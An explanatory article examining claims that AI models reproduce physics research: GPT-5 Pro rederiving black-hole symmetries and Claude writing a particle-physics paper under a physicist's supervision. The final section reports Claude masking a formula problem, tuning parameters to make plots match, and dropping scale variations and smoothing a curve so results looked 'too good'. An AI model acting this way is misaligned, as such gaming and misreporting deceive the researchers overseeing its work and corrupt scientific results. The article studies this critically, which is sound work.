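# Can an AI agent reproduce a specialist physics paper in a fraction of the time? The evidence, and what it says about uneven AI abilities

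## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

In August 2025 Alex Lupsasca, a black hole theorist at Vanderbilt University, gave a problem from his own research to GPT-5 Pro, a large language model that OpenAI had just released. The solution was a set of symmetries in an equation that governs disturbances around a rotating black hole, and he had published it two months earlier. The model's first answer was wrong. After Lupsasca gave it an easier version of the problem, it answered the hard one correctly. The whole exchange took less than half an hour. OpenAI, Harvard and several news outlets have since retold the story. Other physicists have tried language models on known results, open problems and whole papers, with very mixed outcomes.

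The short version of the claim comes from an episode of the Latent Space podcast of 5 May 2026. GPT-5, Lupsasca said there, could reproduce "one of my best papers that took me a very long time" in something like 30 minutes; the wording is from StationLM's *Doing Vibe Physics* (2026), a machine transcript of the episode. He added that hardly anyone had noticed. People on Twitter gave GPT-5 a lukewarm reception because it was no better at writing email, and he remembered thinking that GPT-3, a much older model, could already write email. (So email showed no gain, on his telling, because there was little left to make. That is a different thing from a model being bad at email.)

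In their introduction to the Latent Space episode *Doing Vibe Physics*, the hosts draw a broader claim from this, which they call the story of the "Jagged Frontier". They say that people who use AI for email or routine code see a moderate improvement, while people who push the models to their limits find that those limits have moved. This second claim needs more evidence than the first. One conversation can show that a model solved one problem, but showing that ability grew quickly in physics and slowly elsewhere requires measuring progress in both.

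The details also vary between accounts. OpenAI's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026) gives about 18 minutes and "minimal guidance", and leaves out the failed first attempt. The Latent Space text gives eleven minutes, which looks like a mistake, since in the recorded conversation that is how long an earlier model, o3, spent on a different calculation. Harvard University's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* names the model as GPT-5.2 Pro, a later version. The fullest written record is Lupsasca's section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), which includes the prompts and the failure as well as the success. Where the retellings disagree with it, they are less trustworthy.

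Lupsasca is well qualified to recognise a right answer. He earned his doctorate at Harvard in 2017 under the theorist Andrew Strominger, and he shared a 2024 New Horizons in Physics Prize, an award for early-career researchers, with the astrophysicist Michael Johnson (Vanderbilt University, *Alex Lupsasca wins New Horizons in Physics Prize*, 2023). The prize was for work on photon rings, a feature of black hole images, and that work is not directly connected to the symmetries.

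Lupsasca did not work for OpenAI when he ran the test, but it was not quite an outsider's test. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had challenged him to find a hard problem and suggested the easier one when the first attempt failed. Lupsasca joined in October 2025 as the first recruit to the company's science team, OpenAI for Science, while keeping his post at Vanderbilt, according to Axios' *OpenAI hires black hole physicist in broader science push* (2025). He says he joined because of the test. The written record appeared in November, after he was hired.

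### What a theoretical physics paper contains

A paper in theoretical physics usually has a question, a setup, a calculation, some checks and an interpretation, though seldom under those headings. The paper behind the claim, Lupsasca's *Why there is no Love in black holes* (2025), has all five parts.

Physicists use coefficients called Love numbers, after the mathematician Augustus Love, to describe how strongly a body responds to a tidal pull, such as the Moon's pull on the Earth's oceans. For black holes in general relativity, these numbers are zero. When a quantity is exactly zero, theorists tend to suspect that a symmetry forces it to be, so Lupsasca looked for one.

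In the setup, a theorist decides what to describe and what to ignore. Lupsasca considered only disturbances of a rotating black hole that do not change with time and that look the same all the way around its axis of rotation. These restrictions reduce a long general equation to a short one in two variables.

Lupsasca then looked for the Lie point symmetries of the short equation, which are continuous changes of its variables that turn every solution into another solution. The nineteenth-century method for finding them is to write down the most general change possible, require that it preserve the equation, and solve the resulting large system of conditions. He did this with a package for Mathematica, a program for symbolic algebra, and describes the work as very tedious. He found three symmetries that are not obvious from looking at the equation.

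Checking the symmetries is much quicker than finding them. It involves applying each symmetry to a solution, confirming that the result is also a solution, and confirming that the three symmetries together form a known algebraic structure. The interpretation connects the symmetries to tides. They sort the solutions into two separate families, one for the pull from outside and one for the black hole's response, and Lupsasca argues from that separation that the response must vanish.

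He lists four new results in the paper: the symmetries, the argument about tides, new families of exact solutions, and a change of coordinates that makes the equation look like the one for empty space. The August test covered only the symmetries, and only for the simplest kind of disturbance, while the paper also treats more general kinds. "Reproduce one of my best papers" therefore overstates what the test covered.

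In its favour, Lupsasca wrote in the X thread announcing his move to OpenAI that the physical consequences are relatively easy to work out once the symmetries are known, and that the hard part is finding their precise form, or whether they exist at all. That seems fair as a description of the calculation, but it leaves out the choice of question. Somebody had to decide that this equation, under these restrictions, was worth searching for symmetries, and the model did not make that decision. Lupsasca would probably not object, since on the podcast he called knowing the right question the hardest part of being a scientist and said that AI did not quite have that skill yet.

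### Four meanings of "reproduce"

The most modest meaning of "reproduce" is to rerun existing code. For example, a group publishes its simulation of two colliding black holes, and someone else downloads the program, runs it with the same settings and checks whether it produces the same gravitational-wave signal. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility this way, as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions. Rerunning the code tests whether the original group kept good records, and it requires very little knowledge of physics.

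Paper reproduction requires more, because the results must be recomputed from the text of a paper without its code. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 such tasks. The AI system receives a published paper, for example from plasma physics, writes its own programs, and has to arrive at the same numbers. The paper describes the method, at least in principle, but turning it into a working program still requires getting many small details right at once.

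In a rederivation, the solver gets the question but not the paper. For example, Lupsasca supplied the black hole equation and asked for its symmetries.

The most ambitious meaning of "reproduce" is to arrive at both the question and the result. One of the podcast's hosts brought up a common thought experiment: train a model on nothing written after 1904 and see whether it discovers relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. Nobody would tell the model that anything was wrong with the ordinary idea of time.

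So the claim is about rederiving a central part of one paper, with a warm-up problem as a hint. The four meanings are not steps on a single scale of difficulty, so a system that can rederive a result may still fail to recompute one from a paper that spells out the method. A rederivation may depend on one good idea and end in a formula that anyone can check, while a paper reproduction can fail on a numerical detail that the original paper mentions in half a sentence. Qiu and colleagues chose papers with substantial numerical work over purely analytical derivations, so a paper like Lupsasca's would not have suited their test. An extension, meaning a result that was not known before, does not count as reproduction.

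### Models, agents and what they have already seen

A model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. GPT-5 Pro is a model that can spend many minutes reasoning before it answers. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it run code, use files, search, and work through many steps without a person prompting each one. That software is called the harness. Examples include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

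The harness affects the result. Qiu and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in two harnesses, and its average mark was 34 per cent in Codex and 28.5 per cent in OpenCode. A score in a test of agents therefore belongs to the model and harness together, and "model X scored Y" leaves out the harness. Lupsasca's test was a conversation in ChatGPT in which a person chose every question, so it provides little evidence of how far an agent would get alone with the same problem.

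The training cutoff is the date after which nothing was added to a model's training data. It matters because of contamination, which occurs when a test's answer, or something close to it, is in the model's training data or in a source the model can look up. Lupsasca argues against contamination on the grounds that his paper came out in June 2025, after GPT-5's cutoff.

A training cutoff does not stop a model from searching the web. In a neighbouring section of the GPT-5 report, Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, tested whether the model could improve a theorem from the first version of a recent paper on optimisation. A better version was already online, so he read the record of the model's reasoning to make sure it had not run a search. He also noted that its proof differed from the published one. Lupsasca states in his section that the model had no access to his paper, but he does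 not describe a similar check.

It is harder to rule out that the training data contained related results than that it contained the answer itself. Lupsasca's paper mentions that another physicist, Penna, independently released similar results for the simplest case, the one GPT-5 Pro later solved, while Lupsasca's own work was nearing completion. Penna's paper was probably also too recent for the training data, but anyone who checked only the date of Lupsasca's paper would have missed it.

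The jagged frontier is the idea that AI does well on some tasks and poorly on others that people find similarly hard. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) uses "jagged" in much the same way, to describe systems that win gold medals in mathematics but still fail at some seemingly simple tasks.

### Questions that decide such a claim

In March 2026 a physicist who blogs as 4gravitons read a later OpenAI announcement, about a formula in particle physics, and found that it left out most of what he wanted to know. In *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (2026), he asks what the prompt was, whether the model really succeeded in one go, what the run cost, and how easily the authors or other experts could have done the same. He put the omissions down to custom rather than concealment, since theorists usually leave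 out how they reached a result. That is tolerable in an ordinary paper but, he argued, quite wrong in one that showcases a new technology.

His questions apply to any claim of this kind, but readers also need to know what the model was given, including earlier turns of the conversation and anything it could look up. Bubeck and colleagues themselves warn that results may depend on fine details of the prompts. Readers also need to know what the model produced, since a correct final formula, a full derivation and a finished paper are different products. Finally, someone must have checked the output. In the August test, Lupsasca only needed to compare it with the published answer, which isn't possible when a result is new.

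The half hour has to be compared with the time the work took a human, and accounts of that time differ. Lupsasca wrote in his thread that the symmetries had taken him "days of tough calculation". OpenAI's article describes months of direct work, on top of years spent building the skills. Both may be accurate, the first for the calculation and the second for the project around it, but the apparent speed-up changes by a factor of ten or more depending on which one is used.

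The number of unreported attempts is the hardest thing to find out. Lupsasca reported his failed attempt and said on the podcast that rival companies' models had failed even on the easier problem. Bubeck stated that his experiment was his first of the type and that he had tried no other paper. Most accounts are less definite. Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI for Science, explained why the number of attempts matters on the company's podcast, in *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead* (2025). He said a model working at the limit of its ability might solve a given problem one time in twenty, and a user who gives up after three tries will wrongly conclude that it cannot. Unreported failures can also make a model look more capable than it is. If twenty physicists each give a model one such problem, once, the chance that at least one of them gets a correct answer is about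 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰), and those who don't get one have little reason to report it.

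## What GPT-5 Pro rederived from the black-hole paper

A Love number is, up to convention, the size of a body's gravitational response to another body's pull, divided by the size of that pull. In Newton's theory, the gravitational potential outside a planet with a moon includes both. The moon's pull appears as terms that grow with distance from the planet, such as r² for the simplest kind of stretching, and the planet's response appears as terms that shrink with distance, such as 1/r³.

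The ratio is not zero for neutron stars. When two of them spiral together, each deforms the other, and this changes the gravitational waves they give off. Physicists have already used one such signal, GW170817, to narrow down how matter behaves inside a neutron star (Katagiri, Kimura and colleagues, 2023, *Vanishing Love of Black Holes in General Relativity*).

Black holes, by contrast, do not respond, as physicists knew long before 2025. *Love numbers for the Myers-Perry geometry* (2026), which is mostly about black holes in higher dimensions, calls the four-dimensional result well known and gives a short proof for the simplest kind of field. The solution that stays finite at the horizon, the black hole's edge, is a polynomial in r, so it has no terms that shrink with distance.

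That proves the Love numbers are zero but doesn't explain much about why. According to Katagiri and colleagues, black holes can have nonzero Love numbers in some modified theories of gravity, in more than four dimensions, or with certain kinds of matter around them. Some theorists therefore found the exact zero puzzling, as if somebody had tuned it, and several groups looked for a hidden symmetry. In *Hidden Symmetry of Vanishing Love*, Charalambous, Dubovsky and Ivanov (2021) found one whose core is SL(2,ℝ), a standard group with three independent operations. It holds only in an approximation to the full equation. Lupsasca's symmetry of June 2025 has the same SL(2,ℝ) structure and is exact, but only for disturbances that are the same all the way round the black hole's axis.

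### The equation and its symmetries

Lupsasca gave GPT-5 Pro this equation:

∂_r[Δ ∂_rψ] + ∂_x[(1 − x²) ∂_xψ] = 0, where Δ = r² − 2Mr + a²

Here ψ is the strength of the disturbance, r measures distance from the black hole, and x is the cosine of the angle from the rotation axis, so x is 1 on the axis and 0 at the equator. M is the black hole's mass, and a is its spin per unit of mass. Δ is zero at the horizon. ψ is a scalar field, which has a single number at each point of space, and theorists use it as a simple stand-in for gravity. Real gravitational tides follow a longer version of the same equation.

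The constant ψ = 1 is a solution, since all its derivatives are zero. One of Lupsasca's three symmetries, the operator H₋, turns it into ψ = (r − M)x. That is also a solution, because the first and second terms of the equation, 2(r − M)x and −2(r − M)x, cancel. Another operator, H₊, turns (r − M)x back into 1.

The general method for finding such operators, Lie's algorithm, is easiest to follow without the black hole. If M and a are both zero, space is flat and the equation reduces to Laplace's equation, the most familiar equation for a static field. In cylindrical coordinates, with ρ for the distance from the axis and z for the height along it, the equation is:

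∂²ψ/∂ρ² + ∂²ψ/∂z² + (1/ρ) ∂ψ/∂ρ = 0

This was the warm-up problem. Write the unknown symmetry as ξ∂_ρ + ζ∂_z + σ, where ξ, ζ and σ are unknown functions of ρ and z. Requiring it to turn solutions into solutions gives separate conditions for each order of derivative:

- The second derivatives require ∂ξ/∂ρ = ∂ζ/∂z and ∂ξ/∂z = −∂ζ/∂ρ.
- The first derivatives then require σ to equal ξ/(2ρ) plus a constant.
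- The terms without derivatives require σ itself to solve the flat equation. Combined with the other conditions, this forces ξ = ρ(α + βz), where α and β are constants.

It follows that ζ = αz + β(z² − ρ²)/2 + γ, with a third constant γ. Three free constants mean three independent symmetries (apart from multiplying a solution by a number or adding two solutions together, which works for any linear equation):

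H₊ = ∂_z

H₀ = ρ∂_ρ + z∂_z + ½

H₋ = 2ρz∂_ρ − (ρ² − z²)∂_z + z

H₊ slides a solution along the axis, and H₀ stretches or shrinks it. H₋ amounts to turning space inside out through a sphere, sliding it along the axis, and turning it back.

The same procedure works in principle for the black hole, but Δ and 1 − x² appear in every condition. Lupsasca writes that the calculation became tractable only after he replaced r with a specially chosen new radius.

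### Two sessions, three prompts

Lupsasca's section of the report by Bubeck and colleagues describes two sessions. In the first, he asked for the Lie point symmetries of the black hole equation without any preparation. The model reasoned for 5 minutes and 13 seconds and wrongly answered that there were none beyond trivial scalings.

He then opened a new session, so the failed attempt was not part of the conversation, and asked for the symmetries of the flat equation. After 10 minutes and 27 seconds the model gave all of them. In the same session he repeated his original question about the black hole, and after 18 minutes and 9 seconds the model gave three correct generators. (A generator is an operator like H₊ that produces a whole continuous family of changes.)

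The successful session therefore adds up to 28 minutes and 36 seconds, which is where "under 30 minutes" comes from. With the failed prompt, the total is 33 minutes and 49 seconds. The 18 minutes in OpenAI's article cover only the last answer. Lupsasca recalled on both podcasts that the warm-up took nine minutes, which is a little short but doesn't affect the argument. All these figures count only the model's reasoning time, not the time Lupsasca spent reading answers and deciding what to ask next.

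The eleven minutes that Latent Space cited by mistake came from a calculation about pulsars, which are rotating neutron stars with strong magnetic fields. In *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead*, Lupsasca says he had written the magnetic field around a pulsar as an infinite sum and suspected that a simple formula could replace it. A friend with access to o3 Pro gave the model the sum. It used an identity from a 1950s Norwegian mathematics journal, but its final formula had an incorrect extra factor. Harvard University's article also links the eleven minutes to the pulsar calculation.

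The printed prompts refer to each equation by its number in the GPT-5 report, so Lupsasca must have tidied them for publication. In them, he asks for "the Lie point symmetries". On the podcasts, he recalled asking simply what the symmetries were, and stressed that he had not told the model there were any. The two accounts can both be true, but "Lie point" specifies a class of symmetry with a known method for finding it, which is more help than "symmetries" alone.

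### The warm-up was the same equation

On the OpenAI podcast Lupsasca called the flat problem the "warm-up baby version". His own paper shows that the two problems are much closer than that. Define two new coordinates:

ρ = √(Δ(1 − x²)) and z = (r − M)x

Their derivatives are

∂ρ/∂r = (r − M)(1 − x²)/ρ, ∂ρ/∂x = −xΔ/ρ, ∂z/∂r = x, ∂z/∂x = r − M.

Now rewrite the black hole equation in terms of ρ and z, using the chain rule. The coefficient of ∂²ψ/∂ρ² is (r − M)²(1 − x²) + x²Δ, and the coefficient of ∂²ψ/∂z² is exactly the same. Because Δ equals (r − M)² − (M² − a²), this coefficient simplifies to

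D = (r − M)² − (M² − a²)x².

The mixed derivatives cancel, and so do the first derivatives in z. The first derivative in ρ has the coefficient D/ρ. The left-hand side of the black hole equation is therefore

D × [∂²ψ/∂ρ² + ∂²ψ/∂z² + (1/ρ) ∂ψ/∂ρ].

The bracket is the flat equation from the warm-up. D is positive everywhere outside the horizon, so the whole expression is zero exactly when the bracket is zero. This involves no approximation and holds right up to the horizon. In the new coordinates, the mass and spin drop out of the equation.

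The symmetries carry over as well. In flat space H₊ is just ∂_z, and to use it on the black hole one has to express it in r and x. Inverting the four derivatives above gives ∂r/∂z = xΔ/D and ∂x/∂z = (r − M)(1 − x²)/D, so

H₊ = [xΔ∂_r + (r − M)(1 − x²)∂_x] / [(r − M)² − (M² − a²)x²].

This is the first of the three generators that Bubeck and colleagues print as the model's answer. The other two follow in the same way with more algebra. Their complicated denominator in r and x is just D, the factor by which the two forms of the equation differ.

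So the warm-up and the hard problem were the same problem in different coordinates. Lupsasca found this out only after doing the long calculation, and described the coordinate change as a simpler approach "in retrospect".

The coordinates are more than a century old. *The Kerr Metric* (2014), a review of the theory of rotating black holes, credits the mathematician Hermann Weyl with simplifying the static, non-rotating case in 1917. *Symmetries of Vanishing Nonlinear Love Numbers of Schwarzschild Black Holes* (2024) calls them Weyl canonical coordinates and gives them for a non-rotating black hole as ρ = √Δ sin θ and z = (r − r_s/2) cos θ, where r_s = 2M is the horizon radius and θ is the angle from the axis. Since x = cos θ, these are Lupsasca's formulas with zero spin, and including the spin changes only Δ.

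Other specialists have also encountered the flat equation from the warm-up in this setting. *Black Holes in a Gravitational Field* (2024) writes Einstein's equations for a static, axisymmetric spacetime in Weyl's coordinates, where one of the two unknown functions obeys exactly that equation. A later review, *Love numbers of black holes and compact objects* (2026), points out that the same equation governs a static scalar field around a non-rotating black hole.

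Lupsasca's reference list doesn't include Weyl. The ingredients of his result were already in the literature, but his symmetries for a rotating black hole, and his use of them to explain the Love numbers, don't follow merely from writing down the coordinates. If a specialist can do the long calculation before noticing the short one, the connection is probably much easier to check than to spot.

### What the model still had to do

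When Lupsasca repeated the hard question, the conversation already contained the flat equation and its three symmetries. The symmetries gave a good indication of what an answer might look like, and the flat equation was the one that a clever change of coordinates would lead to. Someone who already knew about Weyl's coordinates would need about a page of algebra to finish.

Nothing in Lupsasca's account suggests that he told the model the two equations were equivalent. He presented the warm-up as the limit in which the black hole has shrunk to nothing. Equations often have symmetries in such a limit that they lose away from it. For example, the flat symmetries are present without a star, but Lupsasca points out that a star breaks them and that no change of coordinates can remove the star. The model had to find out that a black hole is different and then get every coefficient right.

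GPT-5 Pro could have done this in several ways. It might have recognised Weyl's coordinates and converted the flat symmetries, or run Lie's algorithm directly in r and x. Or it might have started from the flat generators, guessed how a black hole would modify them, and adjusted the coefficients until they worked. Lupsasca lists similar possibilities in the report but does not claim to know which is right.

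Bubeck and colleagues print the generators but not the model's reasoning. The generators match those in the June paper very closely, even in how H₋ is split into two pieces, but Lupsasca may have copied them from that paper after checking that the model's version agreed, so we can't infer the model's method from their form. The report links to the shared conversation, but unless the steps appear there, nobody can tell which route the model took.

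How impressive the result is depends on which route the model took. If it used the coordinate change, the hard part was noticing that this would work, and the rest was ordinary calculus. If it ran Lie's algorithm directly, it did in 18 minutes what Lupsasca managed only with a special radius and a software package. On the OpenAI podcast he said that very few people could have done the calculation "the way I did it", which limits the claim to his own method. His days of work and the model's minutes may have gone into two quite different calculations.

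Lupsasca argues that the final generators are "too structured to be a lucky guess". He is surely right, because H₋ alone combines Δ, x, M and a in several places, and an error in any one of them would make it wrong. The same holds for the warm-up, where he takes the appearance of H₋, the least obvious of the three generators, as a sign that the model carried out (or imitated) a real calculation. But the model could still have relied on recall. Lupsasca notes that the symmetries of the flat equation are very old, and Weyl's coordinates date from 1917. The approximate SL(2,ℝ) symmetry that Charalambous and colleagues published in 2021 would also have provided some hint of the same structure here to a model trained on the literature. Lupsasca allows for recall when he suggests that the warm-up may have primed "retrieval or internal pattern activation".

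The failed first prompt is weak evidence for Lupsasca's statement that the model had no access to the assembled answer in his paper. The paper was already online in August, but a model that had looked it up would probably not have replied that the equation had no interesting symmetries. The evidence is weak because the success came in a different session.

### Did the warm-up make the difference?

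Lupsasca concludes that the warm-up helped. He writes in the report that the "scaffolding mattered", and in his X thread that the model "needs priming" on flat space before it can tackle the full problem. This is to be expected, since the two equations are closely related.

Still, Lupsasca's evidence for the effect is only one failure without the warm-up and one success with it. Language models can answer the same question differently from run to run. If the warm-up did nothing and the model solved the black hole problem half the time, a failure followed by a success would still occur in one out of four pairs of attempts. Telling whether the warm-up helped would take many runs with and without it.

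A different kind of test, with an r³ term added to Δ, would show how the model used the hint. The coordinate change works only because Δ is a quadratic in r with leading term r². With the extra term, the equation would look much the same and the warm-up would seem just as relevant, but the same substitution would leave mixed derivatives. A model that simply carried over the flat-space symmetries would then give a wrong answer, while one that checked its work would notice the problem. Without such a test, it is hard to know how far the result extends. Lupsasca concludes more broadly that current models can discover symmetries of equations with non-constant coefficients. His example supports this for an equation whose coefficients become those of flat space in the right coordinates, but most equations do not have this property.

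In the model's favour, Lupsasca fairly points out that the flat limit is the obvious place to start, and that he started there himself. "I think the models are actually really good", he said in *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead*, adding that people could get better at making them think of the warm-up on their own. A physicist using a model this way could think of the flat case without knowing the answer, but would need to doubt the model's first answer. Lupsasca doubted it because he knew the symmetries existed, which nobody working on an open problem would know. On the Latent Space podcast he said that an equation should be expected to have none, so the model's answer of "no symmetries" after five minutes of reasoning would have looked sensible to a researcher without his paper.

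### The rest of the paper

The August test covered only the simplest kind of disturbance, a scalar field, which has spin 0. Light has spin 1 and gravity has spin 2, and Lupsasca's formulas cover all three cases through extra terms that contain the spin s. Tides are gravitational, so the spin-2 case matters most for the tidal Love numbers of a real black hole.

Going from spin 0 to the other spins is not a huge step once you have the coordinate change. Multiplying the field by Δ^(s/2) and using the same ρ and z turns the general equation into the flat one with one extra term, −s²ψ/ρ². The three symmetries still hold with that term, and converting them back to r and x gives exactly the extra terms in Lupsasca's formulas. GPT-5 Pro might well have managed this if Lupsasca had asked, but the August test doesn't show whether it could.

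The new families of solutions follow even more directly from the coordinate change. Each of the three generators has its own family. For H₊, the solutions in flat space have the form J₀(λρ)e^(−λz), where λ is any constant and J₀ is a Bessel function, a standard wave-like function that appears in problems with symmetry around an axis. Replacing the flat ρ and z with the black hole versions gives new exact solutions around the black hole. These cannot be written as a function of r times a function of x, so the usual way of solving the equation would not reveal them.

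The Love-number argument uses H₀, the stretching symmetry, to sort solutions by how they scale with R, where R² = ρ² + z². Solutions that scale as R⁰, R¹, R² and so on describe tides applied from outside, while those that scale as 1/R, 1/R² and so on describe the response. H₋ raises a tidal solution to the next power of R. H₊ lowers it by one power and turns the constant solution into zero. Among the response solutions, H₊ takes 1/R to 1/R² and beyond, while H₋ turns 1/R into zero. No combination of the three operations leads from one set to the other, so Lupsasca concludes that an applied tide cannot produce a response. More simply, the equation is that of empty space, which contains nothing for a tide to deform.

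To get this far from the generators alone, a solver would have to single out H₀, connect its powers of R with pulls and responses, and see why the missing link between the two sets matters. None of these steps takes a long calculation, which fits Lupsasca's view that the consequences follow "with comparatively modest analysis".

However, Lupsasca got the idea for the symmetries' most important application from someone else. In his paper's acknowledgements, he thanks Juan Maldacena, one of the best-known theorists in quantum gravity, for pointing out the connection between the symmetry and the Love numbers. Maldacena also suggested the title. Lupsasca had just found the symmetries and knew the subject extremely well, so although the analysis may have been modest, the idea behind it was not obvious from the formulas. The August test did not cover this part of the work, so it offers no evidence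 that GPT-5 Pro could have done it.

Penna had independently reached the part that GPT-5 Pro reproduced. Lupsasca's bibliography dates Penna's *SL(2,ℝ) families of Kerr black holes* (2025) to May, just before Lupsasca's own paper. By Lupsasca's account, Penna took a completely different approach and connected the scalar symmetries to the Geroch group, an infinite set of transformations that turn one solution of Einstein's equations into another. Penna also recognised the importance of the coordinate change, but did not cover the other spins, the solution families or the link to Love numbers.

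Two specialists independently reached the same result within weeks of each other, using different methods. This suggests that by mid-2025 the result could be found, at least by people who knew where to look, though both still thought it worth publishing as new. GPT-5 Pro found the same three operators two or three months later from the equation and one well-chosen hint, which is a real achievement.

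## A full paper written by Claude under a physicist's supervision

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a widely used textbook on quantum field theory, wanted to know whether a model could produce a whole paper, whereas Lupsasca had asked for one set of formulas and already had the answer. In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, through a calculation that nobody had published. Claude ran inside Claude Code, so it worked as an agent. The paper came out on 5 January 2026, and in March Schwartz described the work in *Vibe physics* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's website. The result was a fairly close extension of his own earlier research.

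### The C-parameter and its shoulder

When an electron and a positron annihilate at high energy, they often produce a quark and an antiquark, which fly apart and turn into two narrow sprays of particles called jets. Sometimes a quark also emits a gluon, the particle that carries the strong nuclear force, and a third jet appears. The C-parameter reduces the shape of all this to one number:

C = (3/2) × Σ |p_i| |p_j| sin²θ_ij / (Σ |p_k|)²

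Here p is a particle's momentum, θ_ij is the angle between two particles, and the sum in the numerator counts each pair twice. Two back-to-back jets give C = 0. Three equally energetic particles at 120 degrees to each other give C = 3/4, the maximum for three massless particles. A higher value requires a fourth particle moving out of the plane of the other three.

Theorists calculate how often each value of C occurs in powers of the strong coupling α_s, which is about 0.118 at the energies that matter here. The lowest order has only three particles. Its curve keeps a finite height right up to C = 3/4 and then drops to zero, and this edge is called a Sudakov shoulder. The next order allows a fourth particle, but it also brings in logarithms that grow without limit as C approaches 3/4 from above. With c = (8/3)(C − 3/4), they are, relative to the height just below the edge,

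(α_s/2π) × [K ln²c + (47/6) ln c],

where K = 17/3 measures how strongly the quark, antiquark and gluon radiate between them. At C ≈ 0.754 this "correction" is about 1.6 times the thing it corrects. Ten times closer to the edge it is about 4 times.

Each further order adds up to two more powers of the logarithm, so calculating a few more orders doesn't help. Resummation means adding up the largest logarithms from every order at once. Similarly, the first few terms of the series 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + … are useless when x is large, but the whole series adds up to e⁻ˣ. Schwartz wanted the result to "next-to-leading logarithmic" accuracy, which includes the largest series of logarithms and the next largest.

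To do this, theorists need a factorization formula, which splits the calculation into pieces that each involve a single energy scale. The hard function describes the three energetic particles, a jet function for each of them describes radiation at narrow angles, and the soft function describes low-energy radiation in all directions. For a collision with energy Q, their natural scales are Q, Q√c and Qc, respectively. The large logarithms come from the ratios between these scales, so none appear when a theorist calculates each piece at its own scale. The theorist then uses known equations to combine the pieces.

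Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber identified the C-parameter's shoulder in 1997 and worked out the logarithms shown above. In 2022 Schwartz, Arindam Bhattacharya and Xiaoyuan Zhang resummed the corresponding logarithms for two related shape measures, thrust and heavy jet mass, so the C-parameter was an obvious next case.

That was why Schwartz chose it. At Harvard, first-year theory students mostly take courses, and second-year students get a well-defined project that is almost guaranteed to work, often a follow-up to an earlier paper. Students in later years take on open-ended questions and choose their own direction. Schwartz reasoned that models could already do the coursework, and that a model that failed at a second-year project would certainly fail at open-ended ones. He was also confident he could do this calculation himself, so he could check each step.

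### One prompt, then 102 tasks

Schwartz first asked all the frontier models to write a complete paper from a single prompt. The paper was to include a derivation of the factorization formula, a comparison with earlier results, checks against a simulation program called EVENT2, and a final plot with uncertainty bands. He writes that all the models "failed pitifully" but doesn't describe how.

So he coached Claude instead, using only text prompts. He could not edit any files or paste in his own calculations, though he could paste in calculations from GPT or Gemini if he had obtained those by text prompts too. The rules kept his algebra out of the project, but he could still contribute his judgement by putting any criticism or advice in a prompt.

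Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each wrote a plan. Schwartz had the models merge the best parts, and Claude expanded the result into 102 tasks in seven stages, from the geometry of the collision to the write-up. Claude wrote the results of each task to a separate file, along with a summary of each stage, so that it could look things up later instead of keeping them in its context. Anthropic has posted two of these files. *Task 1.1* reviews Schwartz's 2022 paper and picks out the points needed for the C-parameter, and *Task 1.2* does the same for Catani and Webber. Claude therefore began with the method it was supposed to extend and the known answer for part of the problem.

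The first pass through the seven stages took about two and a half hours, and Claude needed supervision. It said it was ready for the second stage after completing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first, crashed in the middle of a task, and tried to merge two tasks into one. It probably did not finish the whole plan in that time, because Schwartz had postponed the numerical work and he counts 65 completed tasks at the end of the third day.

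By then Claude had also compiled EVENT2, an old Fortran program, run simulations, and written a 20-page first draft. It had trouble with factors of 2 and with sorting the simulated events into bins, but after a few attempts theory and simulation agreed closely. By 22 December the draft looked professional to Schwartz, but he had not yet read it properly.

### What was wrong with the draft

Schwartz asked Claude to confirm that the draft contained all the results from its task files, and Claude reported that a formula was incorrect. When he questioned a term containing ln 3 that looked wrong to him, Claude conceded that it had been "masking the problem". He dug further and found that it had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors that caused the mismatch. Most of the underlying mistakes were small, and Claude could fix them once he pointed them out.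 After a couple more days, it reported no remaining errors, however he phrased the question.

The plot with the uncertainty band was still wrong. Theorists estimate the uncertainty of such a prediction by varying the energy scales at which they evaluate its pieces, since an exact answer would not depend on that choice. Schwartz had asked for variations of the hard, jet and soft scales. Claude left out the hard variations because they made the band too wide, and then altered the curve to make it smoother. Schwartz's only explanation of how he noticed is that the plots were "too good". He concluded that he would have to check every step himself. In the published version, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), the band covers 495 combinations of settings, with the hard scale varied by a factor of two in either direction. Near the shoulder, the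 band extends 15 to 20 per cent above and below the central curve.

The worst error was in the factorization formula, on which everything later in the paper depended. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it, and Schwartz missed the error at first because the formula looked natural. The draft he was reading, *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder* (2025), is online with Claude listed as co-author. It takes its jet functions from the 2022 work on thrust and heavy jet mass, and presents this as a simplification: "only the soft function requires a new calculation".

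That is wrong for the C-parameter, because the effect of a jet's mass depends on the direction in which the jet splits. In the draft, a jet of mass m raises C by (8/3)m²/Q², whichever way it splits. In the final paper, the increase is (9/2) sin²φ × m²/Q², where φ is the angle between the plane in which the jet splits and the plane of the three jets. A jet that splits within the plane of the three jets therefore does not push C above 3/4. Schwartz needed hours to establish that this was the problem. He then told Claude in two sentences that its "collinear sector" (the part for narrow-angle radiation) was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so and recalculated what followed.

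Comparing the draft with the literature would not have exposed the error. The correct jet functions add a term with ln 3 to the coefficient of the single logarithm, and the correct soft function cancels it exactly, so the coefficient published in 1997 is a poor test of either. The flawed draft reports agreement with Catani and Webber and with EVENT2, and its final coefficients do agree with both.

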